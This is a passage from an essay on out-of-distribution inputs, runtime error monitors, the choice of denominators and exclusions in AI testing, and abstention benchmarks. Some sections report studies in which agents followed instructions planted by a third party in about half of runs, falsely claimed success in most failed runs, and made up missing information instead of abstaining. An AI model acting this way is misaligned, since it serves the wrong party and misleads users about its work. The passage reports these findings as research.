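Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a 25-million-parameter model on simple children's stories written by another language model, which should contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was split into tokens. The researchers then added typos to a growing share of the words and examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates internal activity into features. With a typo in every word, the number of active features in one layer rose by nearly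 30%.

The researchers call the extra features spurious, and they may be right, but some of the features could represent misspellings that really are in the text. The result is weaker evidence that the model misunderstands unfamiliar text than that it processes such text differently.

They also added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gave it to three larger models. Typos in just 5% of the words had a clear effect:

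| Model | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy with typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

These results don't show that typos are out of distribution for the larger models. Internet text is full of typos, so the models' training data almost certainly contained many of them. A typo can remove information that the question needs, or stop a model from recognising a question it has memorised. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a version of the test designed to exclude memorised questions, the effect was similar but somewhat weaker.

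*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) applies the same approach to step-by-step reasoning. The researchers hypothesized that models produce steps resembling those in their training data, so the steps help only when the question also resembles that data. They trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy and varied the task, length and format. For a model that had learned to add three-digit numbers, for example, subtraction would be a change of task, ten-digit numbers a change of length, and "plus" instead of "+" a change of format. The paper reports that step-by-step reasoning became "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

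The experiments are good evidence that writing out steps doesn't guarantee that a model has a general method. But not every failure under a shift supports the stronger claim, suggested by the word "mirage", that the models never reasoned. If the training data didn't determine how to do the new task, even a perfect reasoner could get it wrong, just as someone who had seen only British light switches couldn't work out which way American ones go. A change of format is a fairer test because the right answer stays the same, although a model that has only seen addition written with "+" may fail because it can't read the question in another notation.

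### Can small models stand in for large ones?

One could object that results from small models with narrow training data are weak evidence about large ones. A model trained only on children's stories has had no need to handle typos, and one trained on a few artificial tasks may never need a general method. Broad training could teach a large model both. I think this is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about any particular large model. Controlled studies can show that a certain gap in training data leads to a certain kind of failure, but they can't show which gaps a large model's training data has.

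The typo results partly answer the objection, since all three larger models also lost accuracy. Whether the stronger models coped better depends on the measure. With 5% typos, accuracy fell by 15.7 percentage points for Llama, 7.3 for GPT-4o mini and 4.8 for GPT-5-thinking-nano, so the stronger models lost less. But the number of wrong answers rose by about 47%, 41% and 55% respectively, which shows no such trend. Stronger models have since replaced all three, and their results may differ.

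The materials study is also weaker evidence against scale than it may seem. The researchers added more crystals of the kinds already in the training data and kept hydrogen out. Developers of language models usually add new kinds of text as well as more of the old kinds, and the new kinds can bring a previously unfamiliar input into the training distribution.

### Out of which distribution?

With large models, it is often unclear which distribution an input should be compared with. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the term "out of distribution" but applies it separately to each stage of training. A language model typically learns first from a large body of text, then from examples of instructions with good responses, and then from feedback such as people's preferences. A programming request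 in an odd format may be familiar from the first stage but not the second. If the model mishandles it, Wang and colleagues would call that a failure to follow instructions rather than a lack of knowledge.

This is an improvement because it points to the stage that needs repair. But Wang and colleagues also use "out of distribution" for questions about events after training ended. A model without access to news lacks the information to answer such a question, however familiar the wording. Using the same term for these questions and for unfamiliar inputs hides a difference that matters for judging the model. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the data from the first stage are often partly or wholly unobservable, so their definition can be impossible to apply where it would be most useful.

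Lin and colleagues call the boundary between in and out of distribution "ill-defined" for models that handle both images and text, since these models have no fixed list of classes for a new object to fall outside. They count an object as out of distribution if it has little to do with the main content of the picture or appears in an unusual form. Their benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about such objects, and the ten models they tested did noticeably worse on it than on ordinary cases.

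That result is partly due to the selection method, because Lin and colleagues chose objects that other image-and-text models matched poorly with their descriptions. Those models may share weaknesses with the ones tested. The benchmark is good evidence that current models struggle with incidental and oddly shaped objects, but much weaker evidence that they struggle because the objects are unfamiliar.

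Zhao adds that, for a language model, the distribution includes the prompt format and the scoring method as well as the questions. A model can therefore seem robust because a test happens to resemble its training data, then do badly when the format changes.

I would call an input out of distribution only when somebody can name the reference distribution and say how they compared the input with it. Without access to the training data, a tester can still ask the same questions with and without one change, as Suresh and colleagues did with typos, and report how much the change affected the answers.

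## Deciding while the system runs whether to trust its answer

A monitor has to accept or reject an output while the model is running, often within a fraction of a second and without the right answer to compare it with. A tester who examines a wrong output afterwards has that answer and can spend days checking it.

A monitor can have one of two targets. It can reject inputs that are out of distribution, or it can reject answers that are wrong, which means rejecting every input outside the model scope. Developers often build monitors to catch unfamiliar inputs because they expect the model to get those wrong. But suppose a model receives 1,000 inputs, with these results:

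| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 900 inputs in distribution | 45 | 855 |
| 100 inputs out of distribution | 40 | 60 |

A perfect out-of-distribution detector rejects the 100 unfamiliar inputs and accepts the rest. It catches 40 of the 85 errors, so its recall (the share of errors it catches) is 0.47. It also rejects 60 correct answers, so its precision (the share of its rejections that are errors) is 0.40. Of the answers it accepts, 5% are wrong, compared with 8.5% without a monitor. Better detection can't reduce the 5% further, because this detector already identifies every unfamiliar input.

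Guérin and colleagues point out that the ideal error monitor depends on the model. If developers retrain the model, its scope will probably change, and the ideal monitor will change with it. The ideal out-of-distribution detector, by contrast, changes only if the training data change.

An ideal error monitor is not a realistic goal. With one, a cat-or-dog classifier that saw only cats and dogs could get every answer right by swapping the label after each rejection. The model scope is more useful for scoring real monitors, which testers can do whenever they have inputs with known answers.

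### What a perfect detector misses

Guérin and colleagues measured how much the two targets differ on real images. They paired each of three image collections with nine out-of-distribution sets. Three sets contained new classes, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three had adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a classifier fail. They tested each of the resulting 27 data sets with two neural networks.

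The researchers knew where every image came from, so they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector. With new classes, it typically missed more than 7% of errors (median recall was below 0.93). Recall was lower for altered images and attacks. Precision was always 1 with new classes, because any answer the networks gave was wrong, but it dropped considerably for the other shifts.

Recall also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. For the classifier whose accuracy fell from 93.7% to 55.2% after two steps of brightening, a detector that flags every brightened picture and no others catches 88% of the errors if half the pictures are brightened that much. If only one in ten is, it catches 44%, because most of the errors then come from ordinary pictures. A monitor can therefore catch a much larger share of errors in a test with an even mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs than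 in a system that mostly receives familiar ones.

The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in pairs across all 54 combinations of data set and network. One, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the network's internal representations of the training examples and rejects any input whose representation falls outside them. It clearly had the highest recall when the target was errors, but not when it was unfamiliar inputs. Someone who chose a monitor by how well it detected unfamiliar inputs could therefore pass over the one that catches the most errors.

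When fitting the monitor, the researchers also tried leaving out the training examples that the model gets wrong. Developers usually include these examples, which teaches the monitor to accept some errors. Without them, the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain was small but consistent across the tests, and the change takes almost no extra effort.

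### Two common scores

Most monitors calculate a score for each input and reject the input if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. One of the simplest scores is the maximum softmax probability. A classifier produces one number z_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all classes j

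The score is the largest p_k. If a classifier with three classes produces 4, 1 and 0, the score is 0.94. If it produces 2, 1.5 and 0, the score is 0.57, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would reject the answer. The p_k values add up to 1 whatever the input is, so a cat-or-dog classifier shown an aeroplane still divides that total between "cat" and "dog".

The Mahalanobis distance instead compares the input's features with those of the training data. Features here are the numbers in the network's last internal representation. Let e(x) be the features of input x, μ_c the average features of training examples in class c, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared distance to the nearest class is

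d²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in a direction where the training data vary a lot. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 3 units from the average on the first feature has a squared distance of 9, while an input 20 units from the average on the second has a squared distance of only 4.

Researchers usually summarise such scores by the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. For out-of-distribution detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

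### The dogs that looked like cats

The maximum softmax probability measures how sure the model is about which of its labels to give, and the Mahalanobis distance measures whether the features are unusual. In their 2025 critique of out-of-distribution detection, Li and colleagues argue that neither kind of score measures where an input came from. Either can be normal for an input from a completely different source.

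A network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because its training had never required it to distinguish the two animals. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues estimated how well any formula could separate familiar from unfamiliar images using a network's features. They trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier, on the features of both, whereas an ordinary monitor never gets unfamiliar examples. The oracle still couldn't clearly separate the harder sets, and its error was over 5% even with the largest network they tested. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a classifier that can draw curved boundaries might separate some images that a linear one cannot.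 But the result is good evidence that the features lack much of the necessary information.

The oracle also did much better than the Mahalanobis distance, which gives weight to many features that don't help. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose them without knowing which images the system will receive.

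The maximum softmax probability and similar scores did poorly at separating unfamiliar images from ordinary photographs that contain several objects, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Such photographs are common, and the network splits its probability among the objects in them. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

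Li and colleagues also tried several popular remedies. One is to add an "anything else" class. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Another is to train the network to give low-confidence answers on a large set of unrelated images. This improved detection of most new classes, but it reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by more than 10%.

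Li and colleagues show that modelling the training data and rejecting inputs that are improbable under that model can fail even when the model is exactly right. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers 2 and −2 are equally improbable as familiar inputs, so a detector that uses only the familiar curve treats them alike. But 2 is about 7.4 times as probable under the unfamiliar curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less probable. To tell them apart, the detector needs some information about the unfamiliar inputs.

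### Different targets need different rules

These criticisms are serious if the goal is to know where an input came from, but less so if the goal is to avoid wrong answers. If a photograph could reasonably show a cat or a dog, a monitor should often reject the answer, even when the photograph is entirely familiar.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, set out the best possible rule for each target. To reject errors, a monitor should accept an answer only if

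P(most probable class | x) ≥ 1 − c

where c is the cost of a rejection when a wrong answer costs 1. If c is 0.2, the monitor should accept only answers that are at least 80% likely to be right. To reject unfamiliar inputs, it should accept x only if

p(x | in) / p(x | out) > (1 − π) / π

where p(x | in) and p(x | out) are the probability densities of x among familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and π is the share of inputs that are familiar.

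The two rules disagree about an input that lies far from all the training data but on the cat side of the boundary between cats and dogs. Its class looks certain, but its origin is doubtful. The rules also disagree about a familiar input close to the boundary, where only the class is uncertain.

Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs often do worse at detecting errors. Zhu and colleagues found that, for one network classifying images into 100 classes, the maximum softmax probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85. Energy and ODIN, two scores from out-of-distribution detection, had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.69.

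### Where detecting unfamiliar inputs still helps

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that research on monitors had split into separate fields that seldom compared their methods. They say that the fields used incompatible measures, that most tested only a narrow range of shifts, and that out-of-distribution detection researchers scored monitors on whether they detected unfamiliar images, even when the stated purpose was to catch errors.

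Some measures can even give a better score to a worse classifier, because a monitor may appear to improve when a new training method adds mistakes that are easy to spot. To prevent this, Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve, which counts the errors that still get through. A tester ranks the answers from most to least confident, calculates the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averages the results. If four answers in that order are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is about 0.15. If the wrong answer comes last, the average falls to about 0.06. Better ranking and fewer mistakes both lower the figure. However, an average over every threshold may not suit a system that uses only one, and Jaeger and colleagues accept that some uses need a more specific measure.

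None of the methods tested beat the maximum softmax probability across the full range of shifts. Out-of-distribution methods did best only when the new classes were very different from the training classes. For example, when a network trained on house numbers also received pictures of everyday objects, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.049 and the maximum softmax probability scored 0.053 (lower is better). On corrupted pictures of everyday objects, the Mahalanobis distance did worse, scoring 0.016 against 0.010.

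Newer work on video has produced similar results. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, compared scores for models that identify actions from video and from a record of how its pixels move. By the same measure, the maximum softmax probability beat two out-of-distribution scores on three of four data sets, and on the fourth the result was nearly a tie.

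Rounding can make even this simple score fail. Jaeger and colleagues found that computers often round very high probabilities to exactly 1, which makes many answers look equally certain. For one network, using 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones raised the AUROC for separating right and wrong answers from 0.86 to 0.95.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still most useful when the inputs belong to new classes, because every such input that a monitor rejects is an error avoided. Detection can also work well when developers know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. For example, a factory that sorts apples and pears could photograph the stones and leaves that turn up on its conveyor belt and add a class for them. This approach is much less promising on public roads, where the unfamiliar objects differ each time.

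### Is there a runway in the picture?

A monitor can also check whether the model has found what its task requires. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for a network that locates a runway's four corners in a picture taken during an aircraft's approach.

The researchers first broke the network's internal representations down into 512 recurring patterns. Their images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps, which showed runways in different visual styles. They labelled a pattern "contentful" if it appeared about equally often in all four sources, and "stylistic" if it was concentrated in some of them. They split the patterns at the median, so half received each label. Some contentful patterns responded to runway edges and markings, while some stylistic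 ones responded to things like the texture of the computer graphics. The researchers estimated that contentful patterns made up about 82% of the weight behind the network's output.

The monitor then checks which patterns are present in a new picture:

P(accept) = σ(b + Σ β_j a_j)

Here a_j is 1 if pattern j is present and 0 otherwise, and σ converts the total to a probability. The researchers required b to be zero or negative and every β_j to be zero or positive. The monitor therefore tends to reject a picture unless it finds enough useful patterns, and finding a pattern can never lower the probability. A version using only 34 of the 512 patterns reached an AUROC of 0.96.

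This approach can catch the network giving a confident answer without having found a runway, even when the picture was taken in permitted weather and from a permitted position. An inspector can also look at the 34 patterns and judge whether they make sense, which is much harder to do with a distance in hundreds of dimensions.

However, the test was easier than the task the monitor would face in flight. The pictures it had to reject were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the network could not have done its task. An AUROC of 0.96 is good evidence that the monitor can recognise when the task is impossible, but little evidence that it can catch errors when the runway is visible. The network does make such errors. Its median error was 1.9 pixels, but a number of much larger errors raised the average to 4.4. Valentin and colleagues call the cropped pictures "out of model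 scope" because they lack the necessary features, but Guérin and colleagues use the term for every input the model gets wrong.

### A robot that often succeeded anyway

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a robot monitor that waits to see how the task is going. The paper tests it in simulation with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The tests covered ten tasks under seven kinds of shift, including a moved camera, different lighting and reworded instructions. Of 1,400 shifted runs, 751 succeeded. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% when the objects were in a different layout to 77.5% when the camera had moved.

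Before the robot moved, a detector separated shifted starts from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.945. Some of that performance comes from training on examples of the same seven shifts, since a method without such examples reached only 0.818. The detector flagged 1,184 of the shifted runs, and stopping them all would have prevented 604 failures but also 580 successes.

A second component predicted failure from the type of shift, the robot's movements and the model's internal activity. Its AUROC was 0.685 after 10 actions, 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60. At 60 actions, it flagged 459 of the 649 runs that would fail and 94 of the 751 that would succeed. The robot's behaviour therefore provided information beyond the starting picture.

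Waiting improves the prediction but leaves less time to act on it. For example, a robot stacking plates may have dropped one by its sixtieth action. Sounding an alarm the first time the estimated risk of failure passes 50% doesn't solve this, because the estimate fluctuates. By 60 actions, that rule would have caught 542 failures but also raised false alarms in 381 successful runs.

The system calculates a risk of failure only if the first detector has flagged the start as unfamiliar. The detector missed 216 shifted runs, and 45 of those later failed without receiving a risk score. Zhu and colleagues state that a missing score is not a prediction of success, but an operator who sees no warning could easily mistake it for one.

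### The stall warning on Air France 447

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had a warning that could stop sounding for two different reasons. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected. The two co-pilots lost control of the flight path, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic about four minutes later.

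A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, which reduces this "angle of attack". The A330's stall warning relied on measurements of the angle, but the aircraft's systems also checked whether those measurements were usable. According to an earlier BEA note, reprinted in ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, the systems treated the angle as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. This check is sensible for most purposes, since an airliner in normal flight always flies much faster than that.

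During the stall, however, the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The systems then rejected the angle readings and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot at the controls correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. BEA found that on at least two occasions he appears to have responded by raising the nose, which increased the angle, reduced the measured speed and silenced the warning. The warning therefore seemed to encourage him to raise the nose when he needed to lower it. Every valid angle reading until the end of the flight was at least 35°.

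The range check did not cause the stall, and it may not have changed the outcome. The BEA lists inappropriate control inputs early on and the crew's failure to recognise the stall among the causes. It says the warning's stopping and starting may have made the situation much harder for the captain to understand when he returned to the cockpit, but that it was doubtless already too late to recover.

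The design was flawed because silence could mean either that the aircraft was not stalling or that the system had rejected the measurements. A separate signal for "stall warning unavailable" would have told the two apart. The BEA suggested that it might help to keep the stall warning operating at all times. According to the aviation magazine Flying, the BEA's report also recommended a review of how the warning works at very low airspeeds.

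## Counting failures, exclusions and refusals to answer

Once a tester has made these checks, every result has a label, and somebody has to decide which results go into the score. Suppose a test has 200 instances, and 20 of them are impossible. The system doesn't attempt 30 of the others, and it solves 120 of the 150 it does attempt. Its success rate depends on what the tester leaves out:

| Instances counted | Success rate | Question it answers |
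|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 60% | How often does someone who submits work like this get a right answer? |
| The 180 possible ones | 67% | How often does the system succeed when success is possible? |
| The 150 attempted | 80% | How often does an attempt succeed? |

The 60% is a good guide for a customer only if impossible requests are as common in the customer's work as in the test. If the 20 impossible requests come from faulty tests, like those in SWE-bench Verified, the customer will never meet them, and the 67% is the better guide. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would give the 80%, which comes closest to measuring ability but is also the least reliable, because the system may have attempted the easiest instances. If it had tried the other 30, its success rate on the possible instances could have been between 67% and 83%.

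The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. A second system that attempts all 180 possible instances and solves 130 has a success rate of 72%, whether the rate is calculated over possible instances or attempted ones. This is higher than the first system's rate over possible instances but lower than its rate over attempts. Someone who mainly needs answers would prefer the second system, but it gives 50 wrong answers, compared with 30 from the first.

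### An excuse for every failure

If people can decide that a case was outside the system's range after seeing the result, they can excuse any failure. Even honest testers can inflate a score this way, because they tend to recheck the failures and leave the successes alone. Suppose that 30 of the 150 attempted instances have odd wording that makes no difference to the system, which solves 24 of them and fails six. Removing all 30 leaves 96 successes out of 120, so the score stays at 80%. Removing only the six failures leaves 120 out of 144, or 83%, and more exclusions of this kind would raise the score further.

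Medical researchers face the same problem when they discover that some participants in a randomised trial were ineligible. *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* (Rehman, Ferrand and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin for lung disease in 347 young people with HIV. Inconsistent height measurements had distorted the estimates of lung function, and after a correction 11 participants no longer met the entry criterion. The investigators first suggested withdrawing them. The trial's oversight committees advised keeping them in the main analysis and adding a second analysis without them, partly because lung function varies with the time of day. On a standardised scale, the estimated benefit was 0.06 with the 11 participants and 0.07 without them, and neither figure was clearly different from zero.

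A planned analysis of the participants who had followed the protocol gave a larger estimate, 0.14, but this may not mean that the drug works when people take it properly. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning trials, warns that excluding people who don't follow the protocol can introduce bias, for example because those who do follow it may be healthier anyway. The 80% success rate is biased in a similar way if the system attempts only easy instances.

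The most obvious safeguard is to fix the operating range and the exclusion rules before the test, but these rules won't cover faults that nobody foresaw. A tester who later finds an unsolvable puzzle must either count it unfairly or break the rules. In the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a guideline for reporting trials, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report important changes made after the trial began, with the reasons. A tester can likewise drop the puzzle, explain why, and also give the score with the puzzle included.

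It also helps if the people who judge exclusions don't know the scores. *Statistical analysis plan for transfusion of modified whole blood versus blood components* describes a trial in severely injured patients, where the researchers expect to exclude 10% to 20% of them because of the emergency setting. Two independent researchers will assess eligibility without knowing a patient's treatment or outcome. This takes staff time, and in tests of AI systems it works better for impossible instances than for non-attempts. People can check whether a puzzle has a solution before giving it to any system, but they have to read an output to judge whether it was an attempt, and an expert will often notice that it is wrong. Hiding the answer key and the system's name would help, as would checking successes as well as failures.

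If testers report every denominator, readers can undo an exclusion they disagree with. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, therefore has testers report how they classified refusals, malformed outputs and partial answers. The disadvantage is that without a single headline figure, people can quote whichever figure suits them. But full reporting makes mistakes easier to find. For example, *Matters arising*, a comment on a small trial of clot-dissolving treatment, notes that a diagram gives 13 patients in the analysis of one group, while the text gives 12.

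The same rules should apply to people and to rival systems. If doctors may skip questions outside their specialty and a model may not, their scores have different denominators. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers should disclose such differences. Reports often omit these details. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Of these, 49 reported a comparison with people, but only one stated a time limit for the human test-takers.

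Testing people under matching conditions is expensive. The same exclusion rule can also affect two systems differently. For example, "exclude anything the system couldn't read" might remove 2 instances for one model and 20 for another. Scoring both models only on instances that weren't excluded for either is fairer, but it makes the test smaller.

### Inability and unreliability

A success rate of 80% could mean that a system solves the same four-fifths of the instances every time, or that it solves every instance four times in five. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, separate the two by running each instance several times. They illustrate the method with an imaginary model that makes four attempts at each of ten instances. In good conditions it solves nine on every attempt and the tenth on none, so its success rate is 90%. In worse conditions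 the rate could fall to 60% in different ways:

| What the model loses | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Reliability | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 5 | 2 |

In each row, 24 of the 40 attempts succeed. If a user can check answers easily, a model that has lost only reliability is still useful, because four tries will produce a right answer to nine of the ten instances. A model that has lost only capability will never solve more than six. But if the user can't check the answers, the unreliable model may be worse, because it can't be trusted on any instance.

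Lia and Dipta's experiment used 618 everyday tasks, such as changing a password, in simulated apps. They ran each task without hazards and with up to four. One hazard was a message in which someone other than the user asked for a change to the task. Another was an error that didn't show whether an action had gone through. Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% without hazards to 31.3% with them.

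Thirteen of the models ran every task four times, and all of them lost more capability than reliability. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96% of the clean tasks at least once, but only 44% of the tasks with hazards. The gap between tasks it solved at least once and tasks it solved every time grew from 9 to 27 percentage points, so the share it solved every time fell from about 87% to about 17%. For the weakest models the gap narrowed, because they had solved few tasks every time to begin with.

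It is questionable whether much of what the models lost should be called "capability". When an agent had read the other person's message, it followed that person's instruction in 46% of runs on average. An agent that does this may carry out the wrong task perfectly well. If it fails four times out of four this way, it is making a consistent mistake about whose instructions to follow, which more practice at changing passwords wouldn't correct.

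Four attempts are also too few to show that a model can't do something. A model that solves an instance 20% of the time will fail all four attempts 41% of the time, and one that solves it 90% of the time will succeed on all four only 66% of the time.

### Coverage and selective risk

With the hazards present, an average of 88% of failed runs ended with the agent claiming success. A system that reports when it can't do a task is more useful, but testers need a way to score such reports.

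The usual method reports coverage, which is the share of instances the system answers, and selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers. Suppose that in the test of 200 instances the system declined the 30 it didn't attempt and the 20 impossible ones. It answered 150 instances, so its coverage is 75%, and 30 of those answers were wrong, so its selective risk is 20%. If it had also answered the 20 impossible instances, all of those answers would have been wrong, and coverage would have risen to 85% and selective risk to 29%. Neither figure means much alone, because a system that answers one easy question correctly and declines the rest has a selective risk of zero.

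*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 language models decline questions that have no definite answer, using 20 sets of questions. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is not given. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern something nobody knows. Asking for the missing information or pointing out the problem counts as abstaining.

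Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting these models reason at greater length made their answers more accurate but generally did not help them abstain, and sometimes made them worse at it. Their written reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but they still gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training rewards definite answers, which is plausible because abstention also fell in another model after a stage of training that rewarded verifiably correct answers. However, the 24% figure comes from only two reasoning models, each compared with the model it was built from.

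On the benchmark described in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, but an instruction describing when to abstain helped considerably. The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The paper explains that the benchmark also includes answerable questions to expose such a model, but this works only if readers look at the results for both kinds of question.

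*PhantomBench* (2026) cites later work that also found that reasoning training reduces abstention. Models may fail to abstain partly because they don't act on information they have. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but don't indicate this in their output.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found in five small models that confidence in an answer helps separate right answers from wrong ones but is a poor guide to whether the question was answerable. The models' internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly on one benchmark. A simple program given only the words of the question did nearly as well, so much of that success came from the wording. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on false premises, the internal signal was much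 weaker, though still better than confidence. Wagner therefore recommends separate thresholds for "this answer is probably wrong" and "this question has no answer".

Newer models differ greatly in how often they abstain. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each in two versions. One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Both offered the option of abstaining. These are the results for four of the models:

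| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 99% | 71% |

The risks look alarming partly because half the questions had no right option, so a model that always answers must be wrong at least half the time. More importantly, the eight models abstained only five percentage points more often, on average, when the right option was removed.

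Not knowing the right answers, and so not noticing when they were missing, can't explain all of the models' errors. The published rates imply that Sol chose the right answer about 58% of the time when it was among the options, far more often than guessing would allow, yet Sol hardly ever abstained when the right answer was missing. When Astra answered a question that had a right option, it was right about nine times in ten, but it chose a wrong option on a quarter of the questions that had none. The study's main weakness is that language models wrote and checked the questions, and no expert reviewed them. Some options marked wrong may be correct, in which case choosing them was not an error.

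Robots have a similar problem with instructions they can't or shouldn't carry out. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), two robot-control models abstained only about 12% and 19% of the time when given instructions that were, for example, physically infeasible or contradictory. Warning them about such cases in the prompt raised the rates to 82% and 92%. The models could evidently detect many of the bad instructions, but a buyer would also want to know how often the same warning makes them refuse good ones.

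### Harm in the excluded cases

An instance excluded from an ability score can still matter to someone deciding whether to use the system. In the trial of clot-dissolving treatment, doctors stopped treating one patient because of severe chest pain, and the main analysis left that patient out. The exclusion may be reasonable if the aim is to measure the benefit of a full treatment. But as *Matters arising* points out, the treatment may have caused the pain, and a doctor deciding whether to use it would want to know that.

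Reports of medical trials have to cover harms as well as benefits. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* also recommends reporting who graded the severity of each harm and whether they knew which treatment the patient had received.

AI testers could do the same. Suppose the 200 instances are jobs for an agent that manages customers' files, and in four of the 50 excluded jobs it deletes something it shouldn't. Its success rate on attempted jobs is still 80%, but its safety record should include the four deletions, along with any from the other 150 jobs. That record should be calculated over all 200 jobs, because every job exposed a customer to the risk.

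Somebody also chose to use the system where the harm occurred. The Waymo cars that got stuck in the November 2026 flood may have been outside their operating range, but they still held up traffic. The company had decided to keep part of its fleet on the road that morning. If an airline uses a runway detector in fog against the maker's instructions, the airline is responsible for that decision. If the maker never mentioned fog, or knew that airlines routinely ignored the warning, the maker bears much of the responsibility.

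Makers should record harms from misuse even though they can't answer for all of it, because recording a harm doesn't settle who was at fault. If someone turns on a motorway driving system on a forest track and crashes, the driver may be mostly to blame, but the crash still belongs in the safety record, along with the conditions and the reason for leaving it out of the ability score. If there are many such crashes, the written limit isn't keeping people from using the system there, and the maker should consider a lock that prevents it. Keeping this record also gives makers less reason to specify too narrow a range, since the crashes they exclude from the ability score will still appear in the safety record.

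## What behaviour inside and outside the range shows about how a system works

A score measures how well a system works. Repairing the system, or predicting what it will do in new conditions, also requires knowing how it works. Behaviour inside and outside the operating range provides evidence about different aspects of how it works.

Herbert Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, describes an artefact as an interface between an inner environment (its material and organisation) and an outer environment (its surroundings). The artefact serves its purpose if the two suit each other. A sundial, for example, is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston and useless in an Arctic winter.

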